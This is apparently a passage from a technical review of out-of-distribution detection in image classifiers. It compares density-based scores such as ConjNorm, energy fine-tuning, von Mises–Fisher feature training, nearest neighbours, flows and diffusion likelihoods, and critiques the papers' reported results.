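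In ConjNorm, the sampling density doesn't cancel. ConjNorm picks training images uniformly at random, but their features follow the ID feature density p_in, which is not uniform over feature space. If p_o is a constant c, the expected value is (1/c)·∫ g_k·p_in dz, which is the average of g_k over the data divided by c.

For a single feature z, the function g(z) = exp(−z²/2) has integral √(2π) ≈ 2.507. If the training features are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average of g over them is 1/√(1 + σ²).

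| Standard deviation of the features | Integral of g | Average of g over the features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.507 | 0.894 |
| 1 | 2.507 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 2.507 | 0.447 |

The integral depends only on g, while the average also depends on where the data lie. Dividing the average by a constant c can't make it equal the integral in general, because c would have to be 0.282 for data with a standard deviation of 1 and 0.178 for data with a standard deviation of 2.

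This error can change the ranking because it differs between classes. Suppose the features of one class have a standard deviation of 0.5 and those of another have a standard deviation of 2, and the classes are too far apart to affect each other's averages. The true constants are equal, but the estimate for the tight class is twice as large as the estimate for the loose class. The correction therefore gives images in the tight class half the weight, which moves the score away from the density, because the real density at the centre of the tight class is four times that at the centre of the loose class.

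Dividing by the features' actual density would make the estimator unbiased, but that density is what ConjNorm is meant to estimate. Drawing points from a known distribution instead, such as a fitted Gaussian, would avoid this circularity, though the estimates could be very noisy with hundreds of features.

The estimator is unbiased in a narrower sense. If p_o is 1/N for each of N training images, its expected value is the sum of g_k over those images. This sum normalises over a finite set of points instead of over feature space. The latest version of the paper still claims that the expected value is Φ(k), which it defines as the integral.

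Peng and colleagues also varied the share of training images in the sample from 1% to 100%. FPR95 hardly changed from 10% upwards, and even 1% gave competitive results. They reasonably take this as a sign of robustness, but a stable estimate can still be wrong. In the example with a standard deviation of 1, more data would bring the average closer to 0.707 rather than to the true constant, 2.507.

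The sampling step may still help detection by balancing the classes. Dividing g_k by its average over the training images, Φ(k), gives every class the same average value of g_k/Φ(k). This raises the scores of classes with widely scattered images, which a detector might otherwise reject too often. Using the step for this purpose would need a different justification from the one in the paper.

### Results

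The main CIFAR experiments use a DenseNet with 342 features. The table gives averages over the same six OOD datasets as in the energy experiments. ASH removes a large share of a late layer's activations.

| Score | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 26.55% | 68.45% | 94.57% | 81.19% |
| Mahalanobis | 31.42% | 55.37% | 89.15% | 82.73% |
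| GEM | 29.56% | 49.31% | 92.14% | 86.45% |
| Nearest neighbours | 17.43% | 41.52% | 96.74% | 88.74% |
| ASH | 15.05% | 41.40% | 96.61% | 90.02% |
| ConjNorm | 13.92% | 28.27% | 97.15% | 92.50% |

ConjNorm has the best result in every column. Its FPR95 is lower than ASH's by about 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 13 points on CIFAR-100. On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, its FPR95 rises to 54.47%, which is still lower than the 62.22% for nearest neighbours.

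In the ImageNet experiments, the OOD data are photographs from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places365, and textures. ConjNorm's average FPR95 is 37.04% with MobileNetV2 and 26.49% with ResNet-50. (The paper's text, even in the latest version, gives 21.51% for MobileNetV2, but 37.04% is the average of the results for the four datasets.) With MobileNetV2, ConjNorm's FPR95 is only slightly better than ASH's 38.67%, and ASH has the higher AUROC, 90.95% against 89.98%.

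The abstract says that ConjNorm beats "the current best method" on ImageNet by up to 28.19 points. That is its lead over nearest neighbours with ResNet-50. ReAct, which caps unusually large activations, did much better than nearest neighbours on that network, and ConjNorm's lead over it is 4.94 points. The comparison also varies widely by dataset:

| OOD data, ResNet-50 | ReAct, FPR95 | ConjNorm, FPR95 |
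|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 20.38% | 9.62% |
| SUN | 24.20% | 37.75% |
| Places365 | 33.85% | 48.99% |
| Textures | 47.30% | 9.61% |

ConjNorm does clearly worse on both scene datasets, and its average lead comes mostly from textures. GEM also did well on textures and badly on scenes in Morteza and Li's CIFAR-10 experiments, so methods that measure distance to class means may be generally weak on scenes.

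ConjNorm's lead over the Gaussian baselines seems to depend partly on how those baselines were implemented. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score has an FPR95 of 87.43% and GEM has 58.95%. With the same means and covariance matrix, the two scores should rank inputs almost identically, so the 28-point gap suggests that the baselines differ in some other way.

ConjNorm performs about as well as nearest neighbours when the OOD data resemble the training data. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, its FPR95 is slightly worse (84.87% against 83.28%) and its AUROC is slightly better (75.88% against 75.57%).

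ConjNorm's assumption that all classes are equally common seems to matter less. Peng and colleagues trained a network on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class had 50 times as many images as the rarest. ConjNorm had an average FPR95 of 52.00%, compared with 58.11% for the nearest-neighbour method. When ConjNorm used balanced data for its estimates, with the same network, its average fell to 48.46%.

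ConjNorm also did better with CIDER, a training method that shapes the features, than with another called SupCon (35.73% against 44.43% on CIFAR-100). Peng and colleagues connect this with a bound on the difference between the average estimated density of ID and OOD data. If the OOD features follow a member of the same family with mean μ_out, the difference is at most

(1/K) · Σ_k √(½ · d_φ(μ_k, μ_out)).

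They infer that a large divergence between the means guarantees good performance. But the result is only an upper limit on the difference, so the difference must vanish when the means coincide but can still be small when they are far apart. The proof also assumes that the estimated density never exceeds 1, which is not true of densities in general.

### Choosing p

On both CIFAR datasets, FPR95 was lowest for p between 2 and 3, and the main experiments use 2.2 for CIFAR-10 and 2.5 for CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the chosen values are below 2, at 1.5 for ResNet-50 and 1.8 for MobileNetV2, so activity in a feature that is normally zero for the class counts for less than it would at p = 2. The features therefore depart from the round Gaussian in different directions on CIFAR and ImageNet.

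Peng and colleagues chose p using OOD images from Tiny-ImageNet, after removing classes that also occur in the ID data. A user with only ID data could not do this. Because they selected p for detection performance, its density need not be the one that best fits the features. Comparing the likelihood of held-out ID features under different values of p would test the fit directly but would require a correct estimate of Φ(k).

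In one ablation, Peng and colleagues fixed p at 2.5 or 3 and varied q. The conjugate value p/(p − 1) tended to do best, with an FPR95 nearly 10 points lower than q = 2. They say this echoes the theorem. However, their divergence contains q but not p once the class means are known, so it's unclear what fixing p changed. If p had no other role, the experiment would only be another search over q, and the best q could not depend on p.

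## Training a network to fit a chosen density

A user of ConjNorm has to find a value of p that suits features the network has already learned. Another strategy is to choose the density first and train the network until its logits or features follow it. If this works, the detector uses the right density for the training data, and users don't have to test whether the features are Gaussian. This strategy requires an extra round of training, and some versions also need a set of images to serve as outliers.

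### Energy fine-tuning

Classification training leaves the energy score free to shift by any function of the input. In the paper that introduced the score for detection, Liu and colleagues also propose training this shift. They take a finished classifier and fine-tune it on its own training data together with a large set of outlier images. To the classification loss they add 0.1 times

L = E_in[max(0, a − S(x))²] + E_out[max(0, S(x) − b)²],

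where S is the energy score and the averages run over ID images and outliers. The margins for CIFAR-10 are a = 23 and b = 5, so an ID image adds nothing to the loss once it scores at least 23, and an outlier adds nothing once it scores at most 5. The CIFAR-10 photograph that scored 11.19 before fine-tuning would add 139, while an outlier that scored 7.11, like the house number, would add only 4.5.

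Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin for the gap between in-distribution and outlier scores. The gap stayed stable but the scores drifted, so they kept two margins and chose the margin values using FPR95 on validation data.

Liu and colleagues took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, and removed the images that also appear in CIFAR. Fine-tuning took ten passes over the training data, or about six minutes on one GPU.

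The main comparison is with outlier exposure, an earlier method by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich. It trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on an outlier and uses the top softmax probability as the score. The table gives average FPR95 over the same six OOD datasets as before.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, original network | 33.01% | 73.60% |
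| Mahalanobis, original network | 37.08% | 54.04% |
| Outlier exposure | 8.53% | 58.10% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 3.32% | 47.55% |

Accuracy hardly changed. The classification error went from 5.16% to 4.87% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.04% to 24.58% on CIFAR-100.

On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning reduced the energy score's FPR95 from 85.82% to 28.97% on SVHN, but only from 79.47% to 64.83% on resized LSUN scenes. The Mahalanobis score on the original network had an FPR95 of 21.23% on those scenes, so even fine-tuning with a huge set of outliers didn't make up for the information missing from the logits there.

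### What training against outliers estimates

Energy fine-tuning does not make the score follow the ID density. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, work out which score minimises the expected loss. Let π(x) be the probability that an image x is ID rather than an outlier, when training gives both kinds equal weight. The best score at x minimises

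π(x)·(a − S)² + (1 − π(x))·(S − b)²,

which gives S = b + (a − b)·π(x), or 5 + 18π(x) with the CIFAR-10 margins. If r is the likelihood ratio p_in(x)/p_out(x), with p_out the density of the training outliers, then π = r/(1 + r). The score therefore ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio. The network can reach this score through a shared shift of the logits, so the class probabilities stay correct.

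If the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers, no score does better than the trained one, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. On other outliers, the trained score can do much worse than the ID density. In the earlier example with standard normal ID data and outliers centred at either 3 or −3, training against the outliers at 3 gives a score that ranks inputs by −x. Against outliers at −3, this score has an AUROC of 1.7% and an FPR95 of practically 100%, while the ID density has an AUROC of 96.7%.

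If the training outliers were uniform, the likelihood ratio would rank inputs exactly as the ID density does. Bitterwolf and colleagues tried this by training a network to tell CIFAR-10 from uniform noise. It detected the noise perfectly, but its AUROC averaged only 45.9% over seven other kinds of test data. According to them, uniform noise almost never resembles a real image, so the training does not control the network's output on unfamiliar real images. This is a good reason to use natural images as outliers, even though the score is then no longer a density.

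They also fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network against OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs, because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn that dataset over offensive content. The table gives FPR95.

| Test data | Softmax, ordinary training | Outlier exposure | Energy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages | 63.71% | 3.46% | 1.44% |
| CelebA | 76.00% | 0.45% | 0.15% |
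| SVHN | 47.87% | 9.58% | 10.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.43% | 54.05% | 65.60% |

Energy fine-tuning detects OpenImages and face images almost perfectly, but on CIFAR-100 it does worse than a classifier trained without outliers, and AUROC falls from 89.6% to 76.9%. Perhaps the network separates CIFAR-10 from OpenImages partly by how the images were cropped and shrunk, and CIFAR-100 images look like CIFAR-10 images in that respect.

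Liu and colleagues, who fine-tuned against Tiny Images, got an AUROC of 94% on the same pair, up from 87% for the plain energy score. They removed the CIFAR-100 pictures from Tiny Images, but presumably many similar ones remained. The training recipes also differ, but the contrast fits the theory, since these training outliers were much closer to the test outliers.

Outlier exposure holds up better on CIFAR-100, and its ideal score suggests why. With K classes, that score is

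1/K + π(x)·(max_y p(y | x) − 1/K),

so it also uses the classifier's confidence, which can help when the comparison with the training outliers is uninformative. It can also do harm. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts photographs of one-euro coins by country, where half of the photographs show the side that is the same everywhere. The best prediction for that side gives every country the same probability, which is also what outlier exposure teaches for outliers such as poker chips. The top probability then can't separate the coins from the chips, whereas the fine-tuned energy score can.

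### Density-driven regularisation

Huang and colleagues fine-tune a classifier without a collection of outliers. Their penalty on classes with the wrong share of the total works batch by batch. In a batch of N training images, n_y of them from class y, the condition is

Σᵢ exp(f_y(xᵢ)) / Σᵢ Σ_l exp(f_l(xᵢ)) ≈ n_y/N.

Suppose a batch holds two cats and two trucks. Each cat has a logit of 3 for "cat" and 0 for "truck", and each truck has 1 for "truck" and 0 for "cat". The exponentials of these logits add up to 42.2 for "cat" and 7.4 for "truck", so "cat" has 85% of the total when it should have 50%. Raising each truck's logit for "truck" to 3 would make the shares equal.

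A small batch can miss the exact shares by chance, so the penalty allows for sampling error. For each class, the method multiplies the difference between the two sides by √N, squares it and divides by an estimated variance. If the condition holds, the result T_y follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. The penalty is 0.01 times the average over classes of

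max(0, log(T_y/3.84)),

so a batch that passes the test at the 5% level for every class adds nothing to the loss.

A classifier can meet this condition and still give its highest scores far from the data, as in the restricted number-line example. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second term that uses distorted copies of the training images. They rotate the images by 60 to 300 degrees, rescale them by up to a factor of five and crop them severely. They also include pure noise. If x̃ is a distorted version of x, the term is roughly the exponential of the average of 10·(S(x̃) − S(x)). They add this term to the size of the difference before computing T_y, so the penalty grows when distorted images score as high as the originals.

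This amounts to training against artificial outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this loss, but here too the score may reflect what separates upright photographs from rotated and cropped ones.

With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and a WideResNet, Huang and colleagues' method had an average FPR95 of 13.35% over eleven OOD datasets, compared with 76.50% for the energy score of the original network and 47.33% for energy fine-tuning with 300,000 outlier images. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, energy fine-tuning did slightly better, at 5.57% compared with 6.16% for their method. On ImageNet, their method averaged 13.34% and the plain energy score 37.54%, but they tested no method there that needs outliers.

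The method does not help with every kind of unfamiliar image. Huang and colleagues report in their supplement that fine-tuning the CIFAR-100 network raised FPR95 on CIFAR-10 images from 79.79% to 88.49%. When they fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 network instead, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 images improved slightly, from 50.20% to 47.27%.

It is also unclear how much the consistency condition contributes. With only one of the two terms, average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 41.59%. The main paper attributes this result to the consistency condition, but the supplement attributes it to the distorted images. The supplement is probably right, because this version reduced FPR95 on Gaussian noise from 66.77% to 0.02%, as expected after training on noise. The consistency condition would then account for the further drop to 13.35% with both terms.

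### Features on a sphere

Distributional Representation Learning (DRL), the method of Zhang and colleagues, trains the features to follow a chosen density and uses no outliers. It scales each feature vector z, which has 256 entries, to length 1, so that all features lie on a sphere. Each class k has a learned vector μ_k, and the starting point is a round Gaussian, exp(−‖z − μ_k‖²/2τ), where τ sets the width. On the sphere,

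‖z − μ_k‖² = 1 + ‖μ_k‖² − 2μ_k·z,

and only the last term depends on z. Writing m_k for the direction of μ_k and κ_k = ‖μ_k‖/τ, the class density is

p(z | k) = exp(κ_k m_k·z) / C(κ_k).

This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a Gaussian on a sphere. The concentration κ_k determines how tightly the class clusters around m_k. κ_k depends on the length of μ_k, so the network learns a separate concentration for each class. The ID density is the average of the class densities.

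The normalising constant in d dimensions is

C(κ) = (2π)^(d/2) · I_{d/2−1}(κ) / κ^(d/2−1),

where I is a modified Bessel function. (The paper prints the reciprocal.) In three dimensions this is just 4π·sinh(κ)/κ, which makes it easy to see why the constant matters. Take one class with κ = 1 and another with κ = 10. Their densities peak at 0.18 and 1.59, so the tight class is about 9 times as dense at its centre. Without the constants, the ratio would be exp(10)/exp(1), or about 8,100, and the score would heavily favour images of the tight class.

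The Bessel function is awkward to compute during training, so DRL uses the first term of a series that becomes more accurate in higher dimensions. With 256 features, the next term changes the result by less than 0.1%. Unlike ConjNorm's sampling estimate, this method approximates the integral.

### Fitting the mixture

A correct classifier does not need features that fit the density. A feature vector can lie far from its own class direction and still get the right label if the other directions are further away. DRL therefore adds a second objective to classification, which it optimises in the style of the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm:

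1. In the expectation step, the current network computes q(k | x), the probability of each class given the image, by dividing p(z | k) by the sum of the class densities.
2. In the maximisation step, gradient descent adjusts the network and the vectors μ_k to raise Σ_k q(k | x)·log p(z | k), the log-density of the features averaged over the classes the image might belong to.

The probabilities q soon go out of date, because the network changes with every mini-batch but normally sees each image only once per pass through the data. Zhang and colleagues solve this by making successive mini-batches overlap. Half of each batch repeats images from the previous one. The density objective applies to these repeated images and uses the probabilities that the network computed for them one step earlier. Detection got considerably worse without the overlap.

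Zhang and colleagues argue that the objective is bounded and that the procedure converges. The usual argument for EM assumes fixed data, but here training also moves the features. If all the features of a class gather at m_k, their density grows without limit as κ_k increases. In three dimensions, the peak is about κ_k/(2π). A rising log-density may therefore only mean that the features have bunched together. They support the fit with a plot of the features and with detection results, but a statistical test on held-out ID images would be more convincing.

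### Comparison with CIDER and PALM

CIDER and PALM also place features on a sphere and model them with von Mises–Fisher distributions. CIDER gives each class one direction, or prototype, and trains the network to place the features of that class's images close to it. PALM gives each class several prototypes, which suits classes with varied images. Both fix the length of the prototypes, so every component has the same concentration and the normalising constants cancel. DRL lets the lengths vary, which improved detection in its ablation, and adds the explicit density objective.

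The table gives average FPR95. In the first two rows, the OOD data are SVHN, textures and three sets of scenes. The "harder sets" are CIFAR-10 and three other image sets, all of which resemble CIFAR-100 more closely.

| Test | CIDER | PALM | DRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, usual sets | 12.95% | 14.96% | 11.58% |
| CIFAR-100, usual sets | 46.89% | 28.02% | 35.66% |
| CIFAR-100, harder sets | 77.88% | 64.40% | 60.88% |
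| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 only | 84.87% | 87.25% | 74.12% |

DRL's lead on CIFAR-10 is small and depends on the choice of test sets. It has an FPR95 of 7.91% on SVHN, where PALM gets 0.34%, but on iSUN scenes it gets 11.92% and PALM 34.07%. (The five results in the paper average 11.36% for DRL and 12.79% for CIDER, slightly below the printed averages.)

In the main results, PALM is clearly better than DRL on the usual CIFAR-100 tests, although Zhang and colleagues write that DRL significantly outperforms existing methods. Their appendix gives different results for DRL on the same tests, with FPR95 exactly 10 points lower on every dataset (25.66% on average) and AUROC exactly 4 points higher. By those results, DRL would beat PALM. But five training runs would not differ from the main results by such round numbers, so one of the tables must be wrong.

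The best evidence for DRL comes from the harder sets. Its AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 is 80.93%, compared with 73.30% for CIDER and 72.28% for PALM. PALM is still better on one of the four sets, resized ImageNet images, with 27.02% to DRL's 40.85% (lower is better here). DRL also has a small lead when the CIFAR-100 images have no labels and a second network supplies approximate ones, with 40.66% to PALM's 43.37% (again, lower is better).

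Much of the improvement over post-hoc scores may come from better features rather than a better density. Contrastive training pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images apart, without imposing a density. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, it reduced the FPR95 of a nearest-neighbour score from 29.15% to 13.66%, within about two points of DRL's. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the FPR95 only from 64.63% to 60.22%, so contrastive training doesn't explain DRL's result there.

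### Later von Mises–Fisher methods

Separate concentrations were not new in DRL. SIREN, a 2022 method for object detectors, already learned one for each class, as the thesis *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes. More recent work mostly changes the number of components or the use of the density:

- *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026) lets the number of prototypes per class change during training. It argues that a fixed number is wasteful for simple classes and too small for complex ones.
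- *MARVEL* (2026) applies the distribution to data in which some classes are much rarer than others. The length of a feature vector often reflects how common its class is, so using only the direction removes one source of bias towards common classes.
- *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) places a von Mises–Fisher bump on every training image's features and adds the bumps up. It uses this estimate of the ID density to create artificial outliers for training.
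- *Don't Break the Boundary* (2026) uses several prototypes per class and applies the energy score to the resulting mixture. Its main subject is how to make a network forget classes without harming detection.
- *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) takes the approach from images to time series, with one concentration for all classes.

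Training on synthetic outliers brings back the problem that Bitterwolf and colleagues identified, because the score then depends on where the method places them.

### Where unfamiliar images land

All these methods require training, whereas the main convenience of post-hoc scores is that they work on an already trained network. Energy fine-tuning and density-driven regularisation need only ten passes over the data, but they can change the network's classifications. Huang and colleagues suggest keeping the original network for classification and using the fine-tuned one for detection, which doubles the computation for each input. For DRL, Zhang and colleagues trained the CIFAR networks from scratch for 500 passes, but for a 100-class subset of ImageNet they fine-tuned only the last block of an existing network, for 20 passes.

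The more serious difficulty is that DRL's objective contains only ID images, so even a perfect fit to the mixture would not determine where the network maps OOD images. Le Lan and Dinh's swap of an inlier and an outlier leaves the ID density unchanged, so the fit would be equally good before and after the swap. Feature collapse can also occur whichever density is chosen.

One advantage of the sphere is that its area is finite, so Bishop's assumption of uniform outliers makes sense on it. If the features of unfamiliar images were spread uniformly over a sphere in 256 dimensions, their cosine with any class direction would average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/16. Even the closest of 100 classes would rarely have a cosine above 0.25, so a detector with tight classes would reject nearly all of these images.

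Real unfamiliar images don't behave like this. DRL's CIFAR-100 network accepts 74.12% of CIFAR-10 images at the usual threshold, so it probably maps many of them close to one of its classes. Energy fine-tuning influences where a network maps unfamiliar images, but reliably only for images that resemble the outliers used in training.

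## Flexible density estimates over features

One can fit an estimator that can take almost any shape to a network's features and leave the network unchanged, instead of training the network until its features fit a chosen density. Some estimators store the training features and compare those of each new input with them. Others train a generative model on the features, which usually have between a few hundred and about two thousand dimensions.

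### Kernels and nearest neighbours

The kernel density estimation that Peng and colleagues tried for ConjNorm's normalising constant can also estimate the density of the features directly, with a bump at each training image. For n training images with features z_i in m dimensions, the estimate is

p̂(z) = (1/(n·h^m)) · Σᵢ K((z − zᵢ)/h).

The bump K is usually a standard normal density, and a user can choose the width h that gives held-out ID data the highest likelihood.

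Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use a simpler score. They scale every feature vector to length 1 and measure the distance r_k(z) from the input to its k-th nearest training image:

S(z) = −r_k(z).

This distance ranks inputs by an estimated density. A ball of radius r_k around z contains k of the n training points, so it holds a share of about k/n of the probability. Vectors of length 1 lie on a surface with m − 1 dimensions, where a small ball has a volume of c·r_k^(m−1) for some constant c. Dividing probability by volume gives

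p̂(z) = k / (c·n·r_k^(m−1)).

Since k, n and c are the same for every input, p̂ depends only on r_k and falls as r_k grows. Thresholding −r_k is therefore equivalent to thresholding p̂, and it doesn't require computing c.

The two estimates can differ. Suppose four training points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 6, with h = 1 and k = 2. On a line, the ball is an interval of length 2r_k.

| Input | Kernel estimate | Distance to second neighbour | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
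|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.221 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 2 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.100 | 4 | 0.063 |

The kernel estimate is higher at 6 than at 4 because there is a training point at 6. With k = 2, one isolated training point isn't enough for a high score, so 6 gets the lowest score.

Sun and colleagues also prove that thresholding r_k matches the Bayes-optimal rule when estimated densities replace the true ones. The proof assumes that OOD features are uniformly distributed outside the dense region of the ID data, and it chooses the boundary of that region to make the theorem hold, so it adds little to Bishop's argument.

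### Dimension and memory

Neither estimate is accurate in high dimensions. The error bound that Sun and colleagues cite for the nearest-neighbour estimate shrinks with

(k/n)^(1/(m−1)) + 1/√k.

With 512 features, 50,000 training images and k = 50, the first term is 0.987. For it to fall to 0.5, n would have to be about 10^154 times k. Real features probably vary in far fewer than 512 independent ways, and if they varied in only ten, the term would be 0.5.

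Density estimates can rank inputs usefully even when their values are meaningless. In 512 dimensions, an input 10% further from its neighbours gets an estimated density 10^21 times lower. That ratio isn't credible, but the ranking still works for detection if unfamiliar inputs are further from their neighbours than familiar ones are.

Storing the training features also takes a lot of memory. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features for each. At four bytes per feature, they take up 10.5 gigabytes. The Mahalanobis score needs only a covariance matrix and 1,000 class means, which take up about 25 megabytes.

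Sun and colleagues found that a random 1% of the training images works about as well as the full set. Average FPR95 on ImageNet was 54.68% with the full set and k = 1,000, and 54.32% with 1% of the images and k = 10. The ratio k/n is the same in both cases, so the ball is about the same size.

### How well nearest neighbours detect

Using the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues got an average FPR95 of 29.15% with nearest neighbours and 37.94% with the Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis score was much worse than nearest neighbours on Places365 (83.50% against 47.84%) but much better on SVHN (9.24% against 27.97%).

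On ImageNet with an ordinary ResNet-50, nearest neighbours beat the energy score by about 4 points on average, but that advantage comes entirely from textures, where FPR95 was 10.90%, compared with 53.72% for energy. Energy was better by 4 to 13 points on the other three datasets. The Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 87.43%. Peng and colleagues list the same figure in their ConjNorm results, so they probably took it from this experiment, which would explain why it is so far from their result for GEM.

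Scaling the features to length 1 lowered FPR95 by 61.05 points on an ImageNet network with contrastive training. This helps because ID images tend to have longer feature vectors, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions.

Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that the distance to the k-th neighbour can miss inputs that fall between classes. If a network is trained on cats and dogs, the features of a fox may fall in a narrow gap between the two. The true density there may be low, but the fox's k-th neighbour is near because both classes are close. The energy score has the opposite problem because it is low between classes but can be high far outside them. Their score, NNGuide, multiplies the input's energy score by its average similarity to its ten nearest training images, with each similarity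 weighted by that training image's energy score.

The table gives average FPR95 on ImageNet over five OOD datasets.

| Score | ResNet-50 | MobileNet | ViT-B/16 | RegNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 40.01% | 88.70% | 38.44% | 24.73% |
| Mahalanobis | 44.58% | 64.87% | 39.34% | 32.15% |
| Nearest neighbours | 42.73% | 74.24% | 54.45% | 31.26% |
| NNGuide | 27.81% | 65.92% | 34.20% | 16.53% |

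NNGuide is best on three of the four networks, although it multiplies two scores and the product doesn't estimate a density. When nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis score are compared with each other, each does better on two networks. Sun and colleagues also tested a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on which nearest neighbours beat the Mahalanobis score on all four OOD datasets. Evidently, architecture alone doesn't determine which of the two is better.

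### Normalising flows over features

A normalising flow gives an explicit density and needs no stored training images after training. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* fits Glow to the features of a trained classifier. The flow's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 96.06%, compared with about 6% for Glow on pixels. Moving from pixels to features therefore removes the well-known reversal, at least on this pair. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it scored 85.93%, slightly below the energy score's 88.35%.

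The ImageNet results depend heavily on the OOD data. These are AUROCs with a ResNet-50:

| OOD data | Top softmax probability | ReAct | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 80.49% | 90.44% | 98.20% |
| iNaturalist | 88.39% | 96.43% | 81.75% |
| SUN | 81.64% | 94.42% | 78.61% |
| Places | 80.53% | 91.93% | 72.46% |

The flow has the best result on textures but does worse than the simplest baseline on every other dataset. Scaling the features to length 1 helped here too, raising AUROC on iNaturalist from 49.78% to 81.75%.

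Surprisingly, longer training made detection worse. The flow separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 96.1% after one pass through the data, but only 84.4% after about a thousand. Ordinary overfitting doesn't fully explain the drop, because AUROC began to fall while the likelihoods of both held-out ID images and SVHN images were still rising. A better density estimator didn't reliably improve detection either. Residual flows, which the paper describes as excellent density estimators, did no better than Glow on SVHN and 5.5 points worse on CIFAR-100.

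Scaling the features to length 1 may be part of the problem, because it puts them on the surface of a sphere, which has zero volume in the full feature space. A flow can therefore keep raising the likelihood by concentrating its density ever closer to the surface, which doesn't help distinguish one part of the surface from another.

### From a diffusion model to a log-likelihood

Diffusion models learn to remove noise, but they also assign a density to their inputs through an equation called the probability flow.

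During training, random noise gradually turns a feature vector z(0) into a vector z(1) that is practically standard normal:

dz = f(z, t) dt + g(t) dw.

Here f shrinks the vector, dw is random noise and g sets the noise's strength. The noisy vectors at time t have density p_t, and a network learns to predict the noise in them. Dividing its prediction by the noise's standard deviation and changing the sign gives an estimate of ∇ log p_t(z), which points in the direction in which the density rises fastest.

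With this gradient, one can replace the random process by a deterministic one that has the same density p_t at every time:

dz/dt = v(z, t), where v(z, t) = f(z, t) − ½ g(t)² ∇ log p_t(z).

An input now follows a single path from z(0) to z(1). Where neighbouring paths spread apart, the density along them falls, at a rate given by the divergence ∇·v. Adding up these changes gives

log p₀(z(0)) = log p₁(z(1)) + ∫₀¹ ∇·v(z(t), t) dt.

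The two terms correspond to the latent and volume terms of a normalising flow. If the data are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the paths spread by a factor of 2. The integral is then log 2 = 0.693, and the input 0.5 ends at 1. The standard normal log-density at 1 is −1.419. The sum is −0.726, the log-density of the original data at 0.5.

In practice, a numerical solver follows the path, and random test vectors give an estimate of the divergence that takes little computation. The result, which papers call an exact likelihood, is exact up to numerical error for the density that the learned equation defines. That density can still be far from the density of the data.

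### A diffusion model on ResNet-18 features

Järve and colleagues, who proved that the density is an optimal score against uniform OOD data, suspected that likelihoods fail because they are computed on pixels. To test this, they trained a diffusion model on the 512 features of a ResNet-18. They took the networks and test sets from OpenOOD, a public benchmark, so that they could compare their scores with published methods on the same features. Training ran for 2,000 epochs and took about 200 minutes on either CIFAR dataset and 19 hours on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

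The table gives AUROC on near-OOD datasets. The CIFAR networks are tested on the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet. The ImageNet-200 networks are tested on SSB-hard and NINCO, two sets of images from classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion log-likelihood | 87.29% | 76.23% | 52.24% |
| First term only, log p₁(z(1)) | 89.36% | 75.87% | 59.09% |
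| Diagonal Gaussian | 69.24% | 70.48% | 70.89% |
| Mixture of diagonal Gaussians | 62.90% | 63.58% | 64.85% |
| Kernel density estimate | 59.61% | 55.33% | 50.72% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80% | 80.15% | 82.57% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64% | 80.18% | 81.57% |

Järve and colleagues conclude that the log-likelihoods match the leading methods. This is roughly true on CIFAR-10, where the log-likelihood is about 3 points behind nearest neighbours, but not on ImageNet-200. There it is barely better than guessing and almost 19 points behind a single Gaussian that ignores all correlations between features. Even on far-OOD data, which are easier, the log-likelihood scores 63.83% and nearest neighbours 93.16%.

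They suspect that the diffusion model was too small for 200 classes. This seems plausible, since the same design did much better on CIFAR. (Their printed equation for the path also has g where g² belongs. If the code had the same slip, the reported values would not be the model's log-likelihoods.)

They also say that better density estimators are better at detecting OOD inputs, with ImageNet-200 as the only exception. Their own baselines don't fit this claim well. A mixture of diagonal Gaussians can fit the features at least as closely as a single diagonal Gaussian, which is a special case of it, yet the mixture scores 6 to 7 points lower on all three near-OOD tests.

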